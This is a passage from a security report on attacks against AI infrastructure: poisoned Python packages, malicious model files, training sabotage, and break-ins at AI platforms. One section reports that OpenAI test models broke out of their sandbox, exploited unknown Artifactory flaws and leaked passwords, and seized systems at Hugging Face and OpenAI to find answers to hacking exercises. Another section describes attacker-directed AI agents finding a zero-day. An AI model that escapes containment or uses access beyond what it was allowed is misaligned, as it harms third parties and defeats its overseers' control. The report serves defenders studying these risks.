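However, scrutiny does not explain the kinds of flaw that researchers find. Security specialists have warned for many years against unpacking network messages with pickle, accepting jobs without a login and letting strangers change a server's settings. Attackers targeting a modern browser usually have to defeat several layers of protection that its makers added in response to earlier attacks. Much AI software has not been through that process, and neither have some non-AI products, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, where many flaws are just as basic.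 Public AI software therefore looks weak compared with browsers, but not obviously weaker than these other products.

Rapid development has mixed effects on security. ShadowMQ shows how a rushed or copied piece of code can put the same flaw in five products. But Trend Micro observes that Ollama changes so often that a contestant can work for weeks on an exploit and find that it fails on the latest version. Attackers have the same problem, but only against users who update. Moneycab's *TrendAI* reports a scan that found 12,461 Ollama servers open to the internet, of which only a handful ran the newest version. Old code can also be vulnerable. The Redis flaw from the 2025 contest had been there for about 13 years, and Redis is a general-purpose database that many companies use without any AI.

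The argument from dependencies is stronger. In the vLLM video attack, the vulnerable code was in a dependency of one of vLLM's dependencies, so a company that reviewed only vLLM's own code would have missed it. A server that accepts text, images, audio and video needs a decoder for each, and every decoder adds code that an outsider can reach. A developer can reduce the risk by removing support for formats it doesn't need or by decoding files on a separate machine that has no access to the weights.

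AI servers have many of the same firmware weaknesses as ordinary servers, because the same management controllers run in machines that host websites and payroll systems. The damage can be greater in a training cluster, however, where thousands of nearly identical servers may be working on one job. A single firmware flaw could expose all of them, and disabling even a small share could halt the run.

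All of this evidence concerns products that outsiders can download or buy. Frontier developers often write their own inference and scheduling software, or heavily alter public versions, so an exploit for the public vLLM might fail against them. Findings about the lower layers carry over best, because these developers generally still depend on NVIDIA's drivers and on firmware from their server suppliers.

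Private software also gets less outside help with security. No contest pays people to attack it, and a flaw copied from a public project may remain after the public version is fixed, because the private copy doesn't update automatically. An attacker would struggle to build and test a reliable exploit without the code, but one who had stolen it could search it at leisure and might find flaws that the public projects fixed long ago.

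## Malicious code in packages, model files and training runs: evidence from known cases

Attackers do not need a flaw in AI software if they can get its users to install malicious code. In most known cases, they used a stolen key or exploited the way programmers download software, rather than using a zero-day. Detailed public records exist for these supply-chain attacks. There are far fewer for deliberate sabotage of training, so much of the reasoning about it relies on cases of malware that targeted other kinds of computing.

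### How the SolarWinds attackers got past source code review

A build system turns programmers' source code into the program that customers install. Reviewers usually read only the source code, so the SolarWinds attackers tampered with the build.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program that attackers put on SolarWinds' build server. Every second, it checked whether a build of Orion, the company's network management product, was running. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original when the build ended. The finished product contained the backdoor, but a reviewer who read the file before or after the build would have seen only legitimate code.

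The attackers worked hard to avoid build errors, which would have led SolarWinds' developers to investigate. Their program calculated the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. It swapped the file only if the hash matched the version they had prepared for. They also turned off compiler warnings that their code might have caused.

SolarWinds first said that attackers compromised its development environment in September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021). Its chief executive later said the breach began as early as January 2019, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The attackers practised with test code before adding the backdoor in February 2020, and customers could download infected updates from late March to early June.

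The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The infected updates exposed about 18,000 customers, and SolarWinds estimated that the spies went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them, less than half the number Nevo gave. The victims included nine US federal agencies.

AI developers also build their training and inference software from source code, so a careful review of their repositories would not rule out an attack like this one.

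### Malicious Python packages

A Python project usually depends on other packages, which the tool pip downloads, often from a public index called PyPI. In 2022, the nightly (daily test) version of PyTorch needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Because the PyPI copy took precedence, people who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. This kind of attack is called dependency confusion.

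According to PyTorch, the code collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords), up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines. It sent this data out disguised as the lookups computers make to find internet addresses. It skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes, so it could copy SSH keys but not a large model's weights.

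The code ran only if a program loaded the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected. PyTorch switched to a package with a new name and reserved that name on PyPI. The creator of the malicious package claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data, but nobody had verified this, according to Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI*.

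Other attackers have wanted computing power. In December 2024, two releases of Ultralytics' image-recognition package installed a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines. Users reported two more infected releases after the company published a clean one, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

In March 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP used each set of stolen keys to obtain the next. It started with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that thousands of projects run automatically. Trend Micro (2026) considers scanners unusually dangerous when attackers take them over, because they need permission to read almost everything in the systems they check.

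In late February, an attacker had exploited a badly configured workflow to steal an access token, a kind of digital key, from Trivy's maker, Aqua Security. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials. But on 19 March, attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy add-on for the code-hosting website GitHub. Projects that used those labels therefore received the attackers' code, which collected passwords and keys from their build machines.

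The attackers then released a worm, a self-spreading program, on npm, the main index for JavaScript packages. It stole publishing tokens, found the packages each token controlled and republished them with malicious code. It kept the original descriptions so the packages would look normal. On 22 March, the attackers' server was also distributing a script that wiped machines that appeared to be Iranian and put a backdoor on others.

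The campaign reached LiteLLM on 24 March. Servers running LiteLLM often store keys for many companies' models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to the project's own use of Trivy. The attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. Both collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, and one ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

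The code could also spread through a cluster if it found a suitable credential for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. It could then start containers with high privileges on those machines. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

The number of victims is uncertain. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. A company's domain could appear in the archive merely because a victim had an account with that company. Another security company, CloudSEK, counted about 2,500 exposed organisations, but Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* (2026) notes that CloudSEK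 does not treat exposure as proof of a breach.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March by signing its Docker images and letting only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. An attacker still published another malicious version on 21 October 2026.

The project initially suspected a recently patched vulnerability, but concluded in its final analysis that the attacker had used a leaked key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises that analysis. In May, someone put a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system in a public repository. Staff flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to get into the system and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's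 owner, then used that token to steal the tokens of two engineers.

LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule earlier in the week of the attack so that two engineers could deliver frequent bug fixes. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The official source code for that version was clean, but the attacker had changed the pipeline to use a copy of the repository whose name differed by one hyphen. As at SolarWinds, reviewing the official source would not have revealed the malicious code. The signature showed only that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the package.

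The package had about 49,000 downloads, although automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. It searched for login files for AI coding tools such as Claude and Codex, as well as the usual passwords and keys. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS keys could access. Criminals use such keys to run models at the victim's expense, but running models this way does not give them the weights.

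### Malicious models on public hubs

A model file that runs code when someone loads it can do the same damage as a malicious package. Anyone can upload models to Hugging Face, the largest public hub. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models there that contained harmful code. One gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it. JFrog thought some of the uploads might be researchers' experiments.

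A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. Their creators had used an unusual compression format and deliberately broken each file after the harmful instructions. The scanner failed on the broken files, but the instructions still ran when someone loaded them. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report.

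These findings describe what people uploaded but don't show how many developers loaded it. A company that trains its own models has less need for outside files, but its researchers may still download public models for comparison. Loading a single malicious file on a machine with access to the training cluster could give an attacker a way into the cluster.

### How quickly people noticed

The time to discovery ranged from minutes to months.

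| Case | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About eight months after the first infected update | The security company FireEye found it |
| PyTorch-nightly, 2022 | Up to five days | PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Under an hour | A researcher's computer stopped responding |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Six minutes | Several security companies detected it |

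Luck helped expose the LiteLLM malware in March. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was using the code editor Cursor when his computer ran out of memory, because each new Python process the malware started triggered the malware again. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes this as an unintended effect, so a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for longer. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes.

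TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports the quick detection in October, which depended less on luck because security companies now scan new releases of popular packages. Even so, the package remained on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and the Docker images for more than two and a half hours. Malware that copies passwords as soon as it runs needs much less time. The attacker had also been using the leaked key for 11 days before the release.

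SolarWinds missed some earlier chances to detect the attack. SC Media reports that the company later linked two customer support inquiries to it. The spies made detection harder by leaving the backdoor inactive for about two weeks after installation and following up on very few victims. An attack on one AI company's internal package might be even harder to detect, because no outside companies would be scanning it.

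### Sabotage at ByteDance

The best-known sabotage case in AI training involves an insider. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and developer of the Doubao chatbot, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with model training (Fortune, 2024).

ByteDance then sued, alleging that the intern altered code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company dismissed the intern in August. It asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. These are ByteDance's allegations, and the reports cover the filing of the lawsuit, not a ruling.

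ByteDance said the tampering disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but did not affect official projects or other business. Futurism reports that the company also called some online claims about the damage "seriously exaggerated". ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public, but the amount it claimed suggests it considered the loss serious.

An intern working on a project may already have permission to change its code or use its machines. Patching and password security do little to stop an intern who misuses that access. Requiring a colleague to approve each change would help more, as long as nobody can change the running code without that approval.

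### Malware that quietly corrupts results

States have gone further in hiding sabotage. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by running them past their mechanical limits. HackingPassion recounts that the worm fed false readings to the monitoring software at the same time, so operators who relied on that software had no reason to suspect a problem.

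SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware, built in 2005, that corrupted calculations in certain scientific and engineering software. As Windows loaded the software, the malware used 101 rules to find and change pieces of its code. One of the changes inserted a routine that rescaled numbers in its internal tables, so the software kept running but produced wrong answers.

SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched at least two of the rules. The strongest matches were three packages for tasks such as crash testing, structural analysis and modelling water movement. Such narrow targeting suggests the malware's authors knew which programs their victims used.

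A scientist could have exposed the errors by repeating a calculation on a clean computer. The malware made this less likely by spreading to other computers on the same network, which would then give the same wrong answer. It spread through weak administrator passwords on shared folders, without a zero-day, and avoided machines with common security products.

Someone uploaded Fast16's main file to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, almost ten years before SentinelLABS published its analysis in April 2026. Even then, only one antivirus program flagged it. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (Reversemode, 2026), by an outside researcher, examines the code that alters physics simulations and supports SentinelLABS's finding. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the Chinese security company Antiy, also analyses the samples.

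The evidence about who used fast16, and what damage it did, is weaker. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) judges that it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was deployed against Iran. The name appears in a leaked list that helped NSA operators recognise friendly malware or malware from other governments. One of the matching programs also appears in public reporting on Iran's suspected nuclear weapons research. But SentinelLABS could not identify all the target programs or determine the exact purpose of the sabotage.

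An attacker could not simply reuse this method against AI training, even though training also consists of enormous numbers of calculations. fast16 targeted commercial programs that stayed the same for years, whereas AI developers change their training code often. Training can also adjust to some errors, because each step corrects the weights according to the model's current mistakes. An attacker would have to cause errors large enough to survive that correction but too small to attract attention.

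### Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

Large training runs often fail without being attacked. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, most of them due to hardware. If a saboteur caused a few more crashes, engineers might treat them as routine faults.

Subtle damage is harder to recognise because nobody knows in advance exactly how good a model should be. A disappointing result could come from poor data, a badly chosen setting, a faulty chip or a programming mistake. Two runs that nobody has tampered with can also produce slightly different models, because training starts from random weights and usually processes the data in a random order.

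Suppose that a small model's test score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that sabotage lowers the average score by the same amount. A developer who suspects the code could train several models with it and several with a clean version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of models in each group would have to be about

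n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 16

A large company can afford to train 32 small models, but not 32 models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Small runs would also not trigger malicious code that activates only on a large cluster. And the developer would first need a reason to suspect sabotage.

### What hashes and repeated runs can detect

If a developer records the hashes of its training data, code and checkpoints where the attacker cannot alter them, it can detect any later change to the stored files. The hashes cannot show whether a file was already malicious when the developer recorded them. They can also miss malware like fast16, which changes a program in memory without changing the stored copy.

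Comparing a package with its source code can catch more. After the March attack, LiteLLM's team compared its earlier releases with their source and found them clean. The same check would have exposed the October release, because the official source did not contain the malicious files. SolarWinds' software would have been harder to check because it shipped as compiled programs, which can't be compared directly with source code. Someone would have had to repeat the build on a clean machine and compare the results, which works only if the same source always produces the same program.

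Developers can apply the same idea to training by restarting from an old checkpoint, repeating part of the run on separate machines and comparing the new weights with the originals. The comparison is simple if the two sets should be identical, but parallel hardware makes it difficult to reproduce weights exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, so even runs that nobody has tampered with can produce different weights. Developers can force a fixed order, but this often slows training.

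Repeating only part of a run limits the extra compute needed. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and an attacker tampers with 20 of them. Repeating 50 segments chosen at random adds about 5% to the run's compute and has about a 64% chance of including at least one altered segment.

Repeating a training run on a second set of machines would not reveal the tampering if those machines had the same malware. Fast16 created this problem for scientists on an infected network. Repeating the run would also not reveal malicious training data or source code, because the developer would use the same data and code both times.

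### What has reached leading AI developers

In May 2026, attackers published an infected version of a Python package distributed by Mistral, a leading AI developer, as part of a campaign that also affected more than 170 npm packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the attack reports that the security company Aikido discovered the campaign. Customers use the package to send requests to Mistral's models, so the infected version mainly endangered customers' machines. The incident is not evidence that the attackers reached Mistral's model weights.

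If ByteDance's allegations are true, its case is the clearest example of sabotage inside a large AI developer. It involved an insider and a research project rather than a foreign state or a flagship model.

The risk that a malicious package could be used to steal a frontier model's weights is still inferred from what such packages can do. The malicious March version of LiteLLM could steal cloud credentials and spread through a cluster, which might be enough to copy a checkpoint at a company with weak internal controls. The published accounts report stolen credentials but no theft of weights.

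The evidence for hidden sabotage by a state is more indirect. States, or groups with similar resources, built Stuxnet and fast16 to disrupt technical work without revealing the cause. There is no publicly known case of this happening to a frontier training run, but that is weak reassurance, since fast16 went without public analysis for about twenty years and a developer might blame the damage on bad data or faulty hardware.

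## Break-ins at AI companies and platforms: evidence from incident reports

Incident reports show which weaknesses in AI systems intruders have used. Companies often publish these reports before an investigation has finished, so the first version tends to understate the damage. For each break-in, defenders want to know whether the intruder used a zero-day, what they reached, whether they took any model weights, who noticed and how soon a fix came.

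### Ray clusters without a login

In March 2024, Oligo reported that criminals had been taking over Ray clusters on the open internet since September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Ferra.ru's *Крупнейшая ИИ-платформа подверглась атаке* puts the number of compromised servers in the thousands. The criminals mined cryptocurrency on the servers and installed remote-control tools so they could return. They also reached the victims' internal networks and databases, and their accounts with companies such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe. A customer's OpenAI key can be stolen without breaking into OpenAI, so these thefts are not evidence of a break-in at OpenAI itself.

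Ferra.ru says the attackers also tampered with models during training. Oligo itself claimed only that an attacker who controlled a cluster could alter or steal the models on it.

Anyscale had not published a fix, but most of the ShadowRay attacks count as zero-day attacks only if the term includes known, unpatched flaws. Customers who followed Anyscale's advice to keep Ray off the internet were safe from this campaign.

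In November 2025, the security company Oligo described ShadowRay 2.0, a follow-up to the earlier ShadowRay attacks, in which hijacked Ray clusters searched for other exposed clusters and infected them. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet by then. The attackers limited how much processing power their cryptocurrency-mining software used, which made it harder to notice. One victim's cluster gave them access to about 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets. The attackers kept their code on GitLab, and when GitLab removed it, they moved to GitHub within days.

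### Keys stolen from LiteLLM gateways

Criminals target LiteLLM gateways for the keys they store. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, August 2026) describes attacks that Microsoft saw on exposed gateways. The intruders exploited the gateways, collected credentials, set up persistent access and mined cryptocurrency.

Attackers could enter some LiteLLM gateways without an exploit. Wiz tested 3,074 gateways on the open internet, and 294 (9.6%) accepted the sample administrator key from LiteLLM's documentation, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). Amazon later watched AI agents attack decoy servers that imitated LiteLLM and similar products. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) reports that the agents tried default passwords, unfinished installations,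 exposed settings files and known flaws. One of those flaws had been in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities since May 2025. Amazon could not verify all the successes described in the agents' records.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports findings from Google and Mandiant. In one case, an attacker exploited a LiteLLM flaw (CVE-2026-40217), but intruders most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. They then ran models at the victim's expense or sold the access. One resale service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. An attacker who supplied access to the service made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

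The market for stolen keys helps explain why so few of these reports mention stolen weights. A thief can sell a working key within hours, but selling a large model requires copying the files and finding customers and machines to run it on. A state that wants to study or modify a model would gain much less from a key than from the weights.

### Fireworks and the other platforms breached in autumn 2026

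Fireworks AI runs openly downloadable models for other companies and also stores some of their data. It suffered two break-ins in October 2026.

Fireworks detected the first break-in on 6 October. Someone had used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Fireworks said it had found no evidence that the intruder reached models, training data or users' requests. But Uber, a customer, learned of the break-in on 9 October and concluded four days later that the intruder had accessed personal information, as da Costa reports in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor*. The Russian business magazine Инк puts the number of drivers affected at almost 150,000.

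The second break-in began on 23 October, when attackers compromised a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. They reached those machines the next day. According to Инк, Fireworks noticed suspicious activity that same day. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), summarising Fireworks' notice, reports that the attackers obtained some customers' passwords or keys, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that resells stolen access to language models.

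Identifying the stolen data took much longer. Notion, a Fireworks customer, gives the dates in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later, it warned that they might also have customer data. The final list came on 8 November, 15 days after the break-in, and included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI. Notion's contract barred Fireworks from retaining any of Notion's data.

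An attacker copied records of programmers' sessions using a key that Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given to Fireworks. Some of those records contained passwords, which the attacker used to get into more of Cursor's systems and eventually place a tampered version of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). In the published account, the attacker used stolen credentials throughout and no zero-day.

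Lightning AI, a platform on which developers build and train models, disclosed an incident on 15 October. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists it among nine platforms that reported incidents that month. The count had reached 14 by early November. Many of the attackers targeted stored keys, but Wiz found no flaw common to all the incidents and too little evidence to blame a single group. These findings therefore do not show that Lightning AI's intruders used the same method as those at Fireworks, or that they took model weights.

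Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, argue that these hosting companies became targets because Anthropic made it harder to train rival models on its models' output. Blocked users would have a reason to buy stolen access. The resale market fits this explanation, but customers who only want cheaper access would create the same demand.

### A zero-day in medical-imaging software

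The clearest known case of an attacker using a zero-day against AI software involves MONAI Label, an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train models on them. In September 2026, an attacker directed AI agents at a university's server. The agents found a previously unknown flaw that let someone without an account write files outside the server's storage folder, and later gained full control of the machine. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports these findings from Amazon, which suspects, but has not confirmed, that a second university was compromised.

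Amazon links the attacker to China with moderate confidence. Its evidence includes instructions in simplified Chinese, the time zone in the attacker's settings and the choice of targets. Amazon has not tied the attacker to a known group or shown that a government was involved.

MONAI Label's maintainers added a fix to the source code on 19 October. A month later, they still had not released a version that included it, and the newest release dated from 2024. The software runs without a login unless an administrator turns one on, so a university could have reduced its exposure by restricting access to the server, even before anyone knew of the flaw.

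The attacker exposed the operation by leaving the agents' control panel on the internet without a password. Amazon found the panel, which contained the agents' instructions and a history of their work. Without that mistake, the flaw might still be a zero-day. The published findings describe control of a server but no theft of patient data or model weights.

### OpenAI's test models and Hugging Face

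In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment and into Hugging Face to look for answers to the difficult hacking exercises they had been given. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that it could measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI (2026) says that all the evidence points to the narrow goal of finding those answers.

Inside OpenAI, the models exploited several previously unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory, a server that stores software packages and passes them to other machines. Artifactory was their only approved route to outside software. The models also used passwords that people had left on public websites and, later, a publicly known Linux flaw. OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates.

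| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Models gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find the compromise and take the server offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Models begin using another unknown flaw to reach the internet |
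| 11–13 July | Models compromise part of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its models to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

At Hugging Face, the models ran code on 41 production machines, obtained credentials for several internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets. They went from one machine to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts and that its published software was clean. OpenAI's account describes stolen code, credentials and data, but no stolen weights.

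Hugging Face detected the break-in first. It used language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion within days. Its investigators then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial AI models refused to process the logs because they contained real attack code, so the investigators ran an openly available model on their own machines. They finished the work in hours instead of the usual days.

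OpenAI had more warning but took longer to understand what was happening. Staff investigated the 27 June alert and linked it to the hacking test, but did not think they needed to stop the test. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models three days later, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had left on an outside service.

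Alerts are hard to interpret where hacking is part of the work. An outside attacker in the same environment might also have benefited from the assumption that strange activity was part of a test. On 19 July, the models also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, along with credentials for its store of secrets. OpenAI found no sign that this activity affected customer data.

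The response also shows how hard it is to keep track of models. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models responsible. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from that family, which it had missed because the checkpoint handled little traffic. This checkpoint was on OpenAI's own systems, but a developer that overlooks a running copy of a model might also overlook a stored one.

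JFrog and OpenAI give different impressions of how quickly the flaws were dealt with. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI was running a fully patched system "less than two days after the first security event". This could be true if JFrog is counting from when staff recognised the problem, but not if it is counting from the first exploitation, because the models exploited one Artifactory flaw on 26 June and another from 8 July. OpenAI had blocked the first flaw by 6 July, but the models found others.

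Other Artifactory customers had to wait for JFrog's updates. JFrog announced fixes on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI's first report, though some of the fixes may have been available sooner. The Hacker News noted at the time that JFrog had not said whether anyone had exploited the flaws elsewhere.

### How the cases compare

The table puts the same questions to each case. A dash marks a point that the accounts above leave open.

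| Case | Zero-day? | Who noticed? | Fix | Weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2023–2025 | Only if a disputed, unpatched flaw counts | Oligo | Optional login in late 2025 | Within reach in some clusters |
| LiteLLM gateways, 2026 | Mostly not | Microsoft, Google, Amazon and some victims | Depends on the flaw or stolen key | None reported |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | No, internal credentials | Fireworks | – | Unclear |
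| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | – | Fireworks, the same day | – | Incomplete weights |
| Lightning AI, October 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| MONAI Label, September 2026 | Yes | Amazon | Source code fixed on 19 October, no release a month later | None reported |
| Artifactory and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, several | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | JFrog announced fixes on 27 July | None reported |

Stolen or exposed credentials appear in almost every case, including the one with the most zero-days. OpenAI's models needed unknown flaws to escape the test environment, but they first got into Hugging Face with passwords from public websites. Replacing those passwords would have closed one of their routes, even if nobody knew about the flaws.

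Companies also cannot judge their safety only by how quickly their suppliers release patches. A patch does not cancel stolen keys, so Fireworks' customers had to replace theirs. A patch also does not help customers who have no release to install, as with MONAI Label. Fireworks detected its second intrusion on the day it happened but still lost data, because copying files takes less time than investigating an alert.

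Most of these intruders were easy to notice because they ran up large bills, mined cryptocurrency or, in OpenAI's case, took tens of thousands of automated actions. Like the counts of detected attacks, these reports therefore overrepresent conspicuous intruders.

### Why Google found no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure

Google's September 2026 study found no zero-day exploitation of AI infrastructure, which seems to conflict with the events at Hugging Face two months earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as an attack and as AI infrastructure. Artifactory is a general-purpose product that many software companies use, and the models exploited it inside their own developer's test environment. A count of attacks by criminals and spies could reasonably exclude that exploit.

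The flaws in Hugging Face's own systems are harder to exclude, because Hugging Face is a central part of AI infrastructure and the models broke into it without permission. But flaws in a company's own online service often get no CVE entry, so a study built on CVE entries can miss them. Google's finding is therefore better evidence about AI products that customers install than about services that AI companies run.

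The MONAI Label case makes Google's finding out of date. An attacker has now used a zero-day against software for training AI models, though the known victim was a university server, not a frontier developer. The case does not contradict what Google knew at the time, because Google's data ended in August, before the attack in September and the flaw's CVE entry in November.

The follow-up to ShadowRay happened during the period Google covered, but Google would have had little reason to call a flaw from 2023 a zero-day. A defender who takes "no zero-days" to mean "no attacks on flaws that lack a patch" would overlook this campaign.

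### The public record on stolen weights

As of early December 2026, no intruder had been publicly confirmed to have stolen the complete weights of a leading closed model. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND discusses involved people who already had access to the files.

Fireworks is the closest of these cases, because its notice says that attackers reached weights. How serious this is depends on whether "incomplete" refers to missing files or unfinished training. Attackers who copied only part of a finished model's files may be unable to run it, but those who copied a checkpoint from an unfinished training run may have a working model that is weaker than the final version. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes "partially created" models, which better fits unfinished training.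 It also seems to connect these models with the first break-in, whereas KIberblick connects them with the second.

Even a complete model stolen from Fireworks would probably not have been a frontier developer's private model. The company mainly runs models whose original weights anyone can download, so its customers' private weights are likely adapted versions of these models. Their theft could still hurt the customer who paid for the adaptation. The incident also shows that weights can leak through a supplier's supplier, which matters to any developer that rents machines to train or run its models.

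Some AI companies have kept break-ins quiet. In early 2023, someone got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and read employees' conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public did not learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The intruder reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Suno, which makes music-generating software, discovered a theft of source code in November 2025 and decided that the law did not require it to notify individual customers. The case, covered in Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, became public when the hacker gave material to journalists.

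The law would not necessarily force a developer to announce that its weights had been stolen. Nanos and colleagues note that California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, and the reports are confidential. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office, but these reports need not be public either. A publicly traded developer has a stronger duty to tell investors about a loss that matters to its business, but it must first discover the loss.

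How much public silence proves depends on how likely a theft would be to come out. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a thief has taken a certain model. If *p* is that initial chance and *d* is the chance that a theft would be public by now, the chance after hearing nothing is

*p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*)

For a thief who would probably demand a ransom or publish the files, the chance that the theft would become public (*d*) might be 90%, and the absence of any public report lowers the estimated probability of a theft from 20% to about 2%. For a spy agency that keeps the model to itself, *d* might be 10%, and the estimate falls only to about 18%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often thefts of model weights become public.

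The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not been openly selling or publishing leading closed models. It is weak evidence against a quiet theft by a state, and weaker still against a recent one. An intrusion that began in autumn 2026 and lasted as long as the average BRICKSTORM case would not be discovered until late 2027.

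## AI models as finders of zero-days: evidence from tests and field use

AI models found zero-days in two of the intrusions above: the break-in at Hugging Face and the attack on the university's MONAI Label server. Tests of AI models help show how common such discoveries could become. The tests cover finding a flaw, building an exploit for it and carrying an intrusion through to its goal, and a model can do well at one of these but fail at the next.

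### How a model searches for flaws

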